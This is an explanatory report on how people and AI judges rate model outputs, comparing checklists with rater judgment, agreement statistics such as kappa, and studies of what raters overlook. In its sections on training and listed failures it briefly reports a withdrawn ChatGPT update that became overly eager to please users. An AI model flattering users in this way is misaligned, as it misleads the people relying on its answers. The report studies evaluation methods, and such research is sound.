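# Checklists and Judgment in Human Evaluation of AI Outputs

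## How people rate model outputs

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what an AI model produces. Most of these models are large language models, programs that write text in response to a request, or prompt. A computer can check some of their output automatically, for instance by running a piece of code and looking at the result. Automatic checks are much harder to write for advice, summaries or slide decks, so developers and researchers rely on human readers for these, often alongside other models used as judges.

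A rater, or annotator, is a person who is paid or asked to judge a model's outputs. A red-teamer tries to make a model fail so that its developer can find and fix the problem. One worker may do both jobs. In September 2025 a rater on Google's Gemini models described her work to the Guardian, in an article that the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). She sees a prompt and two responses, picks the response that fits the guidelines better and rates it for violations. Occasionally her task is to stump the model.

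In this report, a guideline is the written instructions, of any length, that a rater or red-teamer works from. It may be a checklist, whose items the rater marks one by one as met or not met. A rubric is a set of scoring criteria, often weighted, for one task or prompt. In judgment-based rating, the rater decides what matters and how much, with few or no written criteria.

Much of this rating is piecework. Nieman Lab profiled a freelance journalist in California who reads anonymized chat histories in half-hour blocks, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour, and rates the model's replies with a rubric. Google does not publish the size of its AI workforce. In The Nation (2025), someone who works with the raters at one of Google's contractors estimated that it includes as many as 12,000 people across seven to ten contractors.

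### Where the ratings go

Developers use some ratings to train the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that the company had to withdraw, describes the training process. The company first trains a base model on sample answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals scores each response, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For that update, one of the signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Developers also commonly use paid raters' choices, by training a second model to predict which answer raters prefer and using its predictions as the score. Training therefore doesn't correct a fault that raters never mark down, and it will make the fault more common if raters happen to like the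 answers that contain it.

Other ratings become benchmark scores. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a test for OpenAI from the work of 44 occupations. Professionals in each occupation compare unlabeled work by models and by a human expert, and the published result is the share of comparisons a model wins or ties. Arena, a public website, ranks models by visitors' votes and, according to Arena's *How It Works*, also passes some of their feedback to developers.

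Ratings also affect whether a company releases a model. Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated test sets, safety evaluations and small user trials, and its staff talk to the new model. Internal and external red-teamers also test models that may be at the frontier. Public bodies have begun to run similar exercises. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by the US standards agency NIST, in which five organizations submitted seven applications for model testing, red-teaming and trials with ordinary users. According to NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, red-teamers try to induce failures, and a separate group, the assessors, annotates what the applications produced.

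### The formats

In the simplest format, the rater chooses the better of two answers. This is quick, and the rater does not have to decide what "good" means in general. The result shows which answer the rater preferred but not why.

Raters can give each answer its own score on a scale. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), four computer science students rated six responses to each instruction from 1 to 5. Such scores can hide differences between systems. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) cites a competition in which text-generation systems with similar human ratings behaved very differently.

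In some evaluations, raters highlight each error in the output and assign it to a category, sometimes with a severity. This shows what went wrong and where, but raters need rules for choosing between categories. Suppose a generated match report says player A scored two points, when A scored one and player B scored two. The error could be a wrong number or a wrong name. One research team settled such cases with a fixed order of preference that puts names before numbers. Annotators following that rule would all mark a wrong name, but their agreement wouldn't establish which error the model had made.

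*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts scoring schemes by how finely they divide quality. A holistic scheme gives one overall verdict, and an analytic scheme gives a separate score for each dimension. An atomic scheme, such as a checklist, uses only yes-or-no criteria, so the rater decides whether the output meets each one without rating the degree.

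Free comment is the least structured format and usually accompanies one of the others. The GDPval graders wrote detailed justifications for their rankings, and OpenAI's researchers later grouped these to find out why models lost, which the rankings alone could not show. They found that some models had promised files and never delivered them, or had ignored the reference data.

### From one question to 182 pages

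Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026, is an example of very short rating instructions. Visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous responses and are told only to vote for the one they prefer, with no criteria for choosing. When the site was called LMArena, it assured visitors that "everyone votes differently, and that's okay".

The students who scored outputs from 1 to 5 had slightly more guidance. Their instructions named three factors in order of importance: fluency, relevance to the instruction, and substance. That ranking is already a strong judgment about what matters, since a fluent output with little substance may score higher than an insightful one that is clumsily written.

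*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) includes a full manual for rating advice from chatbots. The manual defines four scores for each of three dimensions and lists eight common rater errors. Raters who hesitate between two adjacent scores must choose the lower one, but they may not lower a score merely because they would have given different advice. The project does not accept annotation that departs from the manual.

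Google gives the people who rate its search results a 182-page manual, *General Guidelines* (2025), and a large part of it is worked examples. The September 2025 edition added examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions*, 2025).

It is tempting to line these documents up from "free" to "strict" by page count, but the length of a guideline and the freedom of the rater are separate matters. Google's is the longest of the four and not the strictest. Its raters must set aside personal opinions, religious beliefs and political views, and in the same paragraph Google instructs them to "always use your best judgment" and to represent the cultural standards of their region. OpenAI's in-house testers combine a long text with still more latitude. They have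 absorbed the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, but OpenAI also wants their "judgment and taste" about how a model feels in use. The opposite combination is just as possible. A single yes-or-no item takes one line and leaves the rater almost no room. The scheme in NIST's *ARIA Annotation* opens with a question of this type, whether the application violated a guardrail, before annotators go on to describe the content and style of the dialogue. (Researchers call a guideline prescriptive if it imposes one standard on all raters, and descriptive if it invites their own views.)

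Page count is also a poor measure of how much a guideline conveys. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) provides some evidence from AI judges, which marked errors in translations under instructions of varying detail. Long instructions without worked examples did worse than a much shorter version. People may well differ from models, but Google also tells its raters that the examples are very important.

### Failures on and off the list

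Ariel and Laban give the case of a user who has just lost a job, is scared, has two months of savings and wants to know what to do first. Imagine that a model replies with several paragraphs of comfort. The user should take time to process the news, is not alone, and might reach out to friends and family. Now give a rater a short checklist, made up for this purpose:

- Is the tone kind?
- Is every factual statement true?
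- Does the reply comply with the content policy?
- Is it clearly written?

The reply passes all four items but is harmful. Unemployment benefits take two to three weeks to process, so a person who follows the advice and waits spends savings that applying on the first day would have protected. The reply does not mention this delay or the need to look into continued health coverage before canceling a policy.

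A listed failure is a fault that the guideline names or clearly covers. An insult or a false statement would be one here. The missing practical help is an unlisted failure because no item covers it. An unlisted failure is also novel if the people who wrote the guideline did not know of it. These labels depend on the guideline being used. Under Ariel and Laban's manual, the same reply has a listed failure, which they call goal displacement. Raters check for it by mentally deleting every purely comforting sentence and seeing whether an answer remains.

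A test plan can omit a failure that its writers already know about. When OpenAI's staff tried out the ChatGPT update that later proved too eager to please, their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time and its own Model Spec discouraged the behavior.

Long manuals also leave some faults out of the score. Under Ariel and Laban's rules, a confident, detailed and factually wrong answer can earn 2 or 3 points out of 3 for advancing the user's goal. The rater records the error in a notes field, which does not affect this headline score. Ariel and Laban chose this deliberately so that they could measure one failure on its own.

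### Agreement, accuracy and detection

Suppose ten raters apply the four-item checklist to the reply about the lost job, and all of them correctly tick every box. They agree completely, but none of them has reported what is wrong with the reply, either because they missed it or because the form had no place for it.

Studies of human raters can test whether they agree with one another, whether they are right about the faults on a checklist, and whether they notice faults that are not on it. A study may test only one of these. In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether a dissenter was careless or had spotted something a colleague overlooked. Ariel and Laban hired two lay raters for £9 an hour and gave them a condensed version of the rules and 191 responses. On the severity of goal displacement, the raters reached a kappa of 0.79 with each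 other (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect) and 0.82 with the authors' scores. If one accepts the authors' scores as the reference, the second figure is evidence of the raters' accuracy about a listed fault, but neither figure measures what else they might have noticed.

Agreement, accuracy and the detection of unlisted failures also differ in how hard they are to measure, which partly explains what researchers publish. Measuring agreement requires two labels for the same item, and measuring accuracy requires a trusted answer key. To measure the detection of unlisted failures, somebody must know of faults that the guideline leaves out, for example by planting them in the material, and then count how many the raters report. The guideline's writers cannot plant a truly novel failure. They can only check, after a user or a later tester has found it, whether any rater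 had flagged it.

### Why write the rules down, and why not

Consistency is the obvious argument for written rules. Google has said it has more than 10,000 search raters around the world, and their scores would be hard to compare if each rater used their own idea of quality. Written rules also make ratings accountable, because a rater can defend a disputed score by citing a rule, and an outsider can object to the rule itself. Van Miltenburg and colleagues want researchers to publish their final guidelines with their results for much the same reason.

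Rules can be taught, too. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual cycle. Several annotators label the same documents, and the project leaders measure how far they agree and rewrite the unclear passages in the guidelines. Newcomers then practice on documents with known answers. The best example of such teaching is Ariel and Laban's two lay raters, who had no part in the research but could find goal displacement once somebody had described it precisely. Defenders of judgment have to grant that specialists pass on their insight to everyone else by writing failures down.

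One argument for letting raters use their own judgment is that outputs can be flawed in many ways. GDPval graders often weighed structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness, and a checklist covering every possible flaw in a legal memo or an engineering drawing would be very long. van Miltenburg and colleagues warn that a study's goals and expectations can lead researchers to overlook particular kinds of error. They also suggest that researchers discuss what raters put in the category "Other", which is useful only if raters feel free to use it. A NIST official quoted in GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* expects red-teaming and field trials to reveal impacts "not known ahead of time", though this is a prediction, not a finding from the trials.

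Judgment is also sensitive to context. A reply that offers only comfort fails the person who asked what to do first, but it is right for someone whose dog died last night and who wants only to be heard. A rule that every reply must contain practical steps would lower the score of the better reply in the second case. Ariel and Laban foresaw this and wrote a separate rule for it, so a rulebook can handle contexts that its writers anticipated. A good judge can also handle contexts that nobody anticipated, but this takes time, and each GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour.

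## What detailed guidelines do to agreement between raters

Detailed rules can make raters agree far more often, and project leaders commonly treat high agreement as a sign of good labels. How much they should rely on it depends on what kappa, the usual agreement statistic, measures.

### How kappa corrects for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It is misleading when one label is far more common than the other. In a chapter on annotation, Artstein describes a search for gene renamings in a text of over 19,000 tokens (roughly, words), of which about 200 belong to a renaming. If two annotators each marked 200 tokens with no overlap, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

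Kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that raters could reach, and the numerator is the amount they reached. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The two gene annotators would score about −0.01.

Observed agreement is counted directly, but chance agreement depends on an assumption about how raters would behave if they ignored the content, and the versions of kappa differ in that assumption. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70. One rater labels 30 of the 100 utterances as statements, and the other labels 40.

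- Cohen's kappa assumes that each rater keeps their own habits. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.35.
- Fleiss's kappa, which also works for more than two raters, pools everybody's labels into one distribution, here 35% statements. Chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and kappa is 0.34.
- Randolph's kappa treats all categories as equally likely, so chance agreement is 1 divided by the number of categories. With two categories that is 0.5, and kappa is 0.40.

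(Artstein and Poesio list the last two results under older two-rater statistics, Scott's pi and S, which have the same chance terms.)

The choice hardly matters in this example, but it matters a lot when nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose two raters have three categories to choose from but ignore the text, and each labels a random 97% of items "correct" and the rest "incorrect". They will agree on about 94% of items. Cohen's and Fleiss's versions give roughly zero, as they should, but Randolph's gives 0.91.

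When few outputs are flagged, Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa can be low even though raters agree on almost every output. If two raters each flag 2 outputs out of 100 and only one of those outputs is the same, they agree on 98 outputs, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.49. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that such lopsided labels are common in safety evaluation, and therefore gives raw percentages as well. Developers hope attentive raters will notice rare failures, but a rater who reports one that a colleague missed can lower kappa sharply.

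Raw percentages still overstate agreement between raters in most published work. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges against human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. On one widely used test set, raw agreement was 85%, but kappa was only about 0.48. Chance alone can't explain a gap that wide, because 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.70 if the two answers won equally often. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

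A high kappa also doesn't show that the raters are right. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Norman and colleagues found consistent error in two of their AI judges, which repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly when shown the same pairs again, yet both clearly favored one position on the page. One chose the same position in about 69% of its verdicts, although the researchers had shown every pair in both orders. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) concludes that evaluators who have a trusted answer key should score judges against it rather than use kappa, but there is usually no key for unlisted failures.

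### A perfect score with half the faults missing

In an example with invented rates, a model produces 100 outputs. Ten contain a listed fault, ten others contain an unlisted fault, and 80 are fine. Raters either flag an output or pass it, and they never flag one that is fine.

Two raters work from a checklist and flag exactly the ten listed faults. Two other raters work without one, and each independently catches 80% of the listed faults and 50% of the unlisted ones.

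| | Two checklist raters | Two free raters |
|---|---|---|
| Listed faults each rater flags | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Unlisted faults each rater flags | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Observed agreement | 100% | 91.8% |
| Chance agreement (Cohen) | 82% | 77.4% |
| Kappa | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Listed faults at least one rater flags | 10 | 9.6 |
| Unlisted faults at least one rater flags | 0 | 7.5 |

On average, the two free raters give the same verdict on 91.8 of the 100 outputs, made up of all 80 sound outputs, 6.8 with listed faults (both catch 6.4 and both miss 0.4) and 5 with unlisted faults (both catch 2.5 and both miss 2.5). Each rater flags an average of 13 outputs, so chance agreement is 0.13² + 0.87² = 0.774, and kappa is (0.918 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.64.

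A project leader who compared the two teams by kappa would choose the checklist team, which finds no unlisted faults. The free pair's kappa is lower partly because the two raters notice different things, which is also why two of them find more faults than one does. If both free raters always caught the same faults, their kappa would rise to 1.0, but together they would find only 5 unlisted faults instead of 7.5.

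Careless raters and observant raters both lower kappa, so a low kappa isn't necessarily a good sign. If each free rater also flags 10 of the 80 sound outputs at random, kappa falls to about 0.27, but the pair finds no more real faults than before. Someone also has to separate the false alarms from the real faults, which is work that the first version of the example left out.

### One policy or many opinions

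Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that project leaders should decide in advance whether they want raters to disagree. Leaders who want disagreement use descriptive annotation, where the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, leaders choose one belief and write it into the guideline.

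The decision changes what a disagreement means. In a prescriptive project, either a rater has misapplied the guideline or the guideline is unclear, and either can be fixed. In a descriptive project, the two raters may hold different views. One of them may also have made a mistake, but nobody can tell without a reference label. Röttger and colleagues conclude that kappa in a descriptive project measures at best how subjective the task is.

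They also ran an experiment in which they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All three groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

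Agreement was much higher among raters who received the long guideline, and because they were chosen at random, the guideline is very likely the cause. The short definition did not improve agreement. Raters who had it split over much the same posts as raters who were asked for their feelings, so it seems that they also consulted their feelings, despite the official-sounding question. A developer who replaces "which answer is better?" with a sentence or two of criteria may not get more consistent labels.

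The experiment measured agreement on a single yes-or-no question. Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the guideline's verdicts were sound, and the form gave raters no way to report anything else they noticed about a post. They do observe that no guideline covers every case and that raters fall back on personal judgment in the gaps. If so, agreement about an unlisted failure should be closer to 0.15 than to 0.78, even in a project whose overall kappa is excellent. The overall kappa would not show this, because few cases fall in the gaps.

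### When more rules only remove the disagreement

The usual remedy for low agreement is to find the cases that raters dispute and add a rule for each. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) list "Detailed Guidelines Help" as one of seven myths about human annotation. In their experience, making guidelines ever more precise eliminates disagreement without improving the labels, which they call "perfuming the agreement scores".

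Their example comes from the 2002 guidelines for ACE, a project whose annotators labeled relations between people, places and organizations in text. In one sentence, Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". The natural reading is that she has just left the capital. But under the guidelines, "geographic relations are assumed to be static", so the correct label is that she is located there. Raters who follow this rule will agree with one another, even though each of them may be recording something they think is false.

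The rule also discards information. Aroyo and Welty asked raters which medical relation a sentence expresses between two marked terms. Raters all agreed on a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed on one that said people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply, because it only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. A rule could have made them all give the same answer, but then nobody could have told from the labels that the first sentence was clear and the second vague.

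One of Aroyo and Welty's experiments came close to detecting something that wasn't on its list. Groups of 10, 20 and 30 workers sorted 30 sentences into 16 medical relations, or chose "none" or "other". "Other" was the most popular choice over the whole set. Aroyo and Welty took this to mean that their list of relations suited the sentences badly. They could not have learned this from one rater per sentence, or if the guideline had told raters to pick the closest relation on the list.

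Their claim about quality is less well supported than their claim about agreement. They offer examples and experience from their own projects, not a trial in which some raters get long guidelines, others get short ones and a third party judges the labels. Such a trial would be hard to run on their terms, because they deny that most sentences have a single correct label to judge against. The Lewinsky case is persuasive because most readers will agree that the rule gives the wrong answer there, but it doesn't show how often rules give wrong answers.

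A good reply is that some people who use labels need a single policy. Röttger and colleagues give the example of content moderation at a social media company. If two moderators treat the same post differently, one of the platform's users has reason to complain, and the company can't use labels that reflect many private policies to train a model to apply its own. For this purpose, even an arbitrary rule, like the one that settled whether a match report had the wrong name or the wrong number, may be better than none.

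The reply works for a developer who has already decided what counts as a failure and wants everyone to apply that decision, but not for one who wants to learn about failures nobody has thought of. A disagreement that the rule suppresses may be the first sign of such a failure. It is a mistake to collect labels for the first purpose and then cite their kappa as evidence that the guideline covers what matters.

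### The same label for different reasons

Even when raters agree on a label, they may not be applying the same rule. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two pairs of annotators apply 12 guidelines to 200 sentences from news articles. One pair labelled each sentence subjective or objective. The other pair never saw these labels and instead said which guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers converted their answers into labels.

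The two pairs agreed about equally well on labels, with Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to kappa) ranging from 0.46 to 0.62 over two batches. The second pair's agreement on guidelines was only 0.29 in one batch and 0.39 in the other. That pair cited different guidelines for 115 sentences but gave 66 of them the same label, and an ordinary project would have counted those 66 as agreements.

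The annotators who only chose labels said they consulted the guidelines mainly for hard sentences and otherwise relied on their own criteria. They may have absorbed the rules by then or had similar tastes to begin with, and the labels don't show which. Each group had only two people, so the study is too small to give reliable rates. Asking for reasons also took longer, at about 150 minutes per hundred sentences compared with 60 for labels alone. The study does show a way to test whether a guideline has any effect.

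*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, suggests a more worrying source of agreement. Several of the papers describe workers who suppress their own reading of an item and guess what the client wants, because the client may refuse to pay for an unusual answer. A rater in that position has a reason not to report a fault that the checklist omits. The review also cites a system that simulates juries of different composition. Changing the jurors altered 14% of its verdicts on whether a comment was toxic, and a majority vote hides this dependence on who is voting.

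Röttger and colleagues raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 by changing the instructions, without having to dismiss anyone, so Munir and colleagues overstate when they go on to say that high agreement scores require "eliminating divergent annotators or labels". Their review is also a thematic reading of the literature, so it can show that researchers keep reporting this pressure on workers, but not how much of the agreement in a typical dataset comes from it.

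### Whole answers or single sentences

A guideline also determines how much text a rater judges at once. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, tested this with six physicians hired through a freelance platform at $25 an hour. They took 100 questions patients had sent to a health app and collected three answers to each, from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each of the 300 answers on correctness, relevance to the question and whether it disclosed risks.

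In the coarse design, the physicians rated the answer as a whole. In the fine design, they saw the whole answer but rated up to six randomly chosen sentences, highlighted one at a time. They alternated between the designs in blocks. Both designs came with a detailed codebook of definitions and examples, so the study compares rating whole answers with rating single sentences, not long guidelines with short ones.

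Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa. The fine design has two figures because they calculated agreement once sentence by sentence and once after combining the sentence ratings into a yes or no for each answer.

| | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Disclosure of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

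Breaking the answer up therefore improved agreement on correctness but badly reduced it on relevance. Agreement about risks was poor throughout, and the size of the improvement depended on the scoring. Rating by sentence also took almost twice as long, with a mean of 460 seconds per answer against 239. The physicians found it harder and more demanding, although they reported less frustration and felt they had done the job better. They were equally confident in their ratings in both designs. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results and took about as long as the coarse design.

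Bologna and colleagues' explanation is based on where the evidence for each judgment lies. A rater with medical knowledge can recognize a wrong dose from the sentence that contains it. Relevance depends on the question and the rest of the answer, so a background sentence may look irrelevant to one rater and useful to another. To notice a missing warning, the rater has to imagine the answer the patient should have received and compare it with the actual one, which is difficult in any format and especially unnatural with one sentence highlighted. This explanation fits the physicians' comments that sentence rating was harder where context mattered.

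Such a procedure would probably miss the fault in the comforting reply to the user who had lost a job, because the fault isn't in any single sentence.

There are two reasons for caution about the rise in agreement on correctness. The first is that the physicians almost never objected to a sentence in the fine design, where average correctness was between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 for all three sources of answers. When raters approve nearly every sentence, Randolph's kappa is high even if they object to different ones. Two people who each approved a random 97% of sentences would score 0.91, as high as the physicians did. Bologna and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa because they think it captures agreement among experts better than Fleiss's does, but here it can't distinguish physicians who spot the same errors from physicians who spot hardly any.

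The other reason concerns the answers that physicians had written. Their correctness score was 0.78 in the coarse design and 0.99 in the fine one. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the coarse ratings were biased, because the physicians' answers were the shortest and raters may have mistaken length for substance. If so, rating each sentence would be the fairer method. But raters may also have marked a short answer down because it left out something important, which ratings of single sentences would miss. The study can't show which explanation is right, because nobody had planted omissions in the answers or listed those already there. It measured how far physicians agreed about risks, not how many missing warnings they caught. Bologna and colleagues propose that future studies try a checklist of risks, which would list some of these omissions as failures.

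### Disagreement that better wording may not reach

Raters sometimes disagree because the case itself is unclear, and then a better guideline can do little. In HealthBench, an OpenAI test, an AI model grades replies to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. For comparison with the AI grader, physicians also judged whether a set of replies met such criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Physicians judging the same case disagreed 22.5% of the time, even though they were applying the same criterion.

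Differences among the 34 criteria explained about 16% of the variation in whether a reply passed, but only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences in the physicians' leniency explained 2.4% of the pass-or-fail variation. Most of the disagreement was specific to the individual case. Longer criteria did not produce significantly more or less disagreement. Criteria with evaluative words such as "appropriate" produced slightly more disagreement than those that gave a plain fact to check.

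The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the user's message lacked context or was ambiguous as when nothing was uncertain. The odds did not change when the medical question had no settled answer. Apparently, physicians can agree on how a model should handle an open question but fill in a missing patient history differently. This suggests adding details to the test case before adding clauses to the rubric, though even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

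These figures describe differences among the criteria of a single test. Borgohain and Mariathas did not compare physicians who had a rubric with physicians who had none. Such a comparison could still show a large effect, as one did for hate speech.

### Clearer rubrics for AI judges

Since AI judges now do much of the rating, researchers can easily test many versions of a rubric. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) took existing human scores for student essays and for how well models followed instructions, then asked two models to score the same texts with the original or edited rubrics. Adding representative examples and context tended to bring the models' scores closer to the human scores, while making the rubrics more complex tended to move them further away.

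The benefit depended on the model. For the organization of one set of essays, the full set of edits raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores from 0.50 to 0.54 but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.53. The human raters used the original rubrics throughout, so the results don't measure how the edits would have affected them.

Huynh and colleagues had human scores as a target. In an October 2026 experiment, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to do without them. They reasoned that if several AI judges disagree about a clause in the rubric, the clause is probably unclear and rewriting it should help. They split each rubric into separate criteria and had five models apply them to a set of trial items. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, was then given the disputed items and the judges' reasons, and rewrote the criteria that had divided the judges most. As a control,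 the same model rewrote an equal number of other criteria from the same rubric.

On a collection of news summaries, the method raised agreement among the judges, as intended, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting the other criteria had almost no effect, so the gain depended on editing the disputed clauses. But the judges agreed no more closely with the human experts who had rated the same summaries. Their rank correlation with the experts was 0.50 with the original rubric and 0.49 with the clarified one, a difference well within the margin of error.

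Han and Kim think that the editing model had no information about which reading of an ambiguous clause the human raters had in mind. Its edit imposed one reading, and the judges all followed it. This is the Lewinsky problem again, except that here no person chose the rule.

This result has several limits. On HealthBench and on a set of chatbot conversations, the edits produced no clear gain even in the judges' agreement with one another. On HealthBench the method changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, covering 15% of the items, so an effect would have been easy to miss. Three of the five judges were Claude models, including the one that did the editing. Han and Kim also caution that not detecting a change in agreement with people does not prove there was none. The judges were all models, and human raters could respond differently to a clarified rubric, particularly if they can ask its writer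 what a clause means.

Han and Kim still consider the judges' disagreement useful for locating the ambiguous clauses. To decide what those clauses should mean, they recommend going back to the original instructions or collecting a small set of human labels.

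## How instructions and quality checks direct raters' attention

Suppose a rater receives the comforting reply to the user who has lost a job, along with the four-item checklist on tone, truth, policy and clarity. She reads the reply with those four questions in mind, answers them and submits the form. To report the missing advice about unemployment benefits, she would have to look beyond the checklist, recognize the omission as a fault, find a place for it on the form, and accept the risk that a quality check will count her answer as an error.

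The best evidence about what people miss while reading comes from medicine and laboratory search tasks, where researchers can plant something and count how many people find it. The evidence about what gets lost in reporting and scoring is more limited, consisting mostly of workers' accounts and calculations based on the scoring rules.

### Looking at a gorilla and not seeing it

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else. In a 2013 study by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched five sets of chest CT images for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to the last set. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the 24 radiologists missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training who did the same task. Eye tracking showed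 that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) review this experiment and its successors in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. They point out that Drew's team asked three increasingly specific questions about what people had noticed but did not report which answers counted as noticing. Only four of the 49 participants saw the gorilla, so the experiment also can't show whether expertise helps.

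Later gorilla studies found similarly low detection rates but also have limitations. Of 51 chiropractic students, 10% to 20% noticed each of three gorillas in a series of X-rays, but anyone who spotted the first would have been looking for the others. In an online survey of 699 anesthesiologists and trainees, 4.9% reported a gorilla's head in the shadow of a patient's heart. The survey only asked for comments on the case, so some respondents may have seen the gorilla and not mentioned it.

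### A tumor with and without a tick list

In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) tested radiologists with abnormalities they should report, because radiologists have no professional reason to look for gorillas. They asked 50 radiologists to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm in a series of CT scans, and gave no instructions about other abnormalities. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. When asked directly afterwards whether that scan had shown signs of breast cancer, 33 radiologists (66%) said no. Fifteen (30%) missed the lymph nodes.

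Radiologists who missed the mass were about as experienced, and about as good at finding nodules, as those who found it. On average, they looked at the mass for half a second, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who found it, although individuals varied widely. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where someone searching for lung nodules has little reason to look. Williams and colleagues think this may be why more people missed it than missed the lymph nodes.

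Another 30 radiologists then saw the same scan with a list of findings to tick: lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, or nothing major. Only one (3%) missed the mass and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. This group also worked online, saw two scans instead of seven and did not have to click on each nodule, but the drop in the share who missed the mass, from 66% to 3%, is hard to explain by those differences alone.

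The result is evidence for checklists as much as against narrow instructions. Experts forget to check things they know well, and a list reminds them. Hults and colleagues cite a study of brain scans in which radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two colleagues who were told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. A rater who would not have thought to check whether a reply mentions side effects will probably do so if it is on the list.

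In these studies, the reminder helped with listed abnormalities. Williams and colleagues did not plant anything outside the tick list, so their second study can't show whether ticking boxes made radiologists more or less likely to notice an unlisted abnormality. Lists may also prompt false alarms. Fourteen of the 30 radiologists ticked pneumonia, which is not among the abnormalities that the researchers describe in the scan.

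Raters can also read a checklist item without checking for it. In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020), people memorized some specific pictures and some broad categories, such as "animals", and then searched displays for any of them. In earlier work with this task, when category targets were rare, people missed 36.6% of them but only 3.6% of the specific pictures. Occasional reminders did not help, and neither did asking for separate answers about the pictures and the categories. Misses fell markedly only when people had to confirm whether each target was present in every display, which took much longer. An instruction to report "any other serious problem" is at least as vague as "animals", and raters may neglect it in the same way.

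### Reading text

People can also overlook things in written material. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe the abnormalities in them. One report contained a sentence that did not belong. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead". For the others, it described a normal eye examination in the middle of a passage about bones. Of the physicians who were given the television line, 75% reacted to it, but only 21.7% of the others reacted to the eye examination.

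This experiment is probably the closest of these to rating AI outputs, since a language model's mistakes usually look like the text around them. However, the low figure may understate how many physicians noticed the stray sentence. Kates and colleagues asked for abnormalities, and normal pupils are not one, so a physician could have noticed the sentence and seen no reason to mention it.

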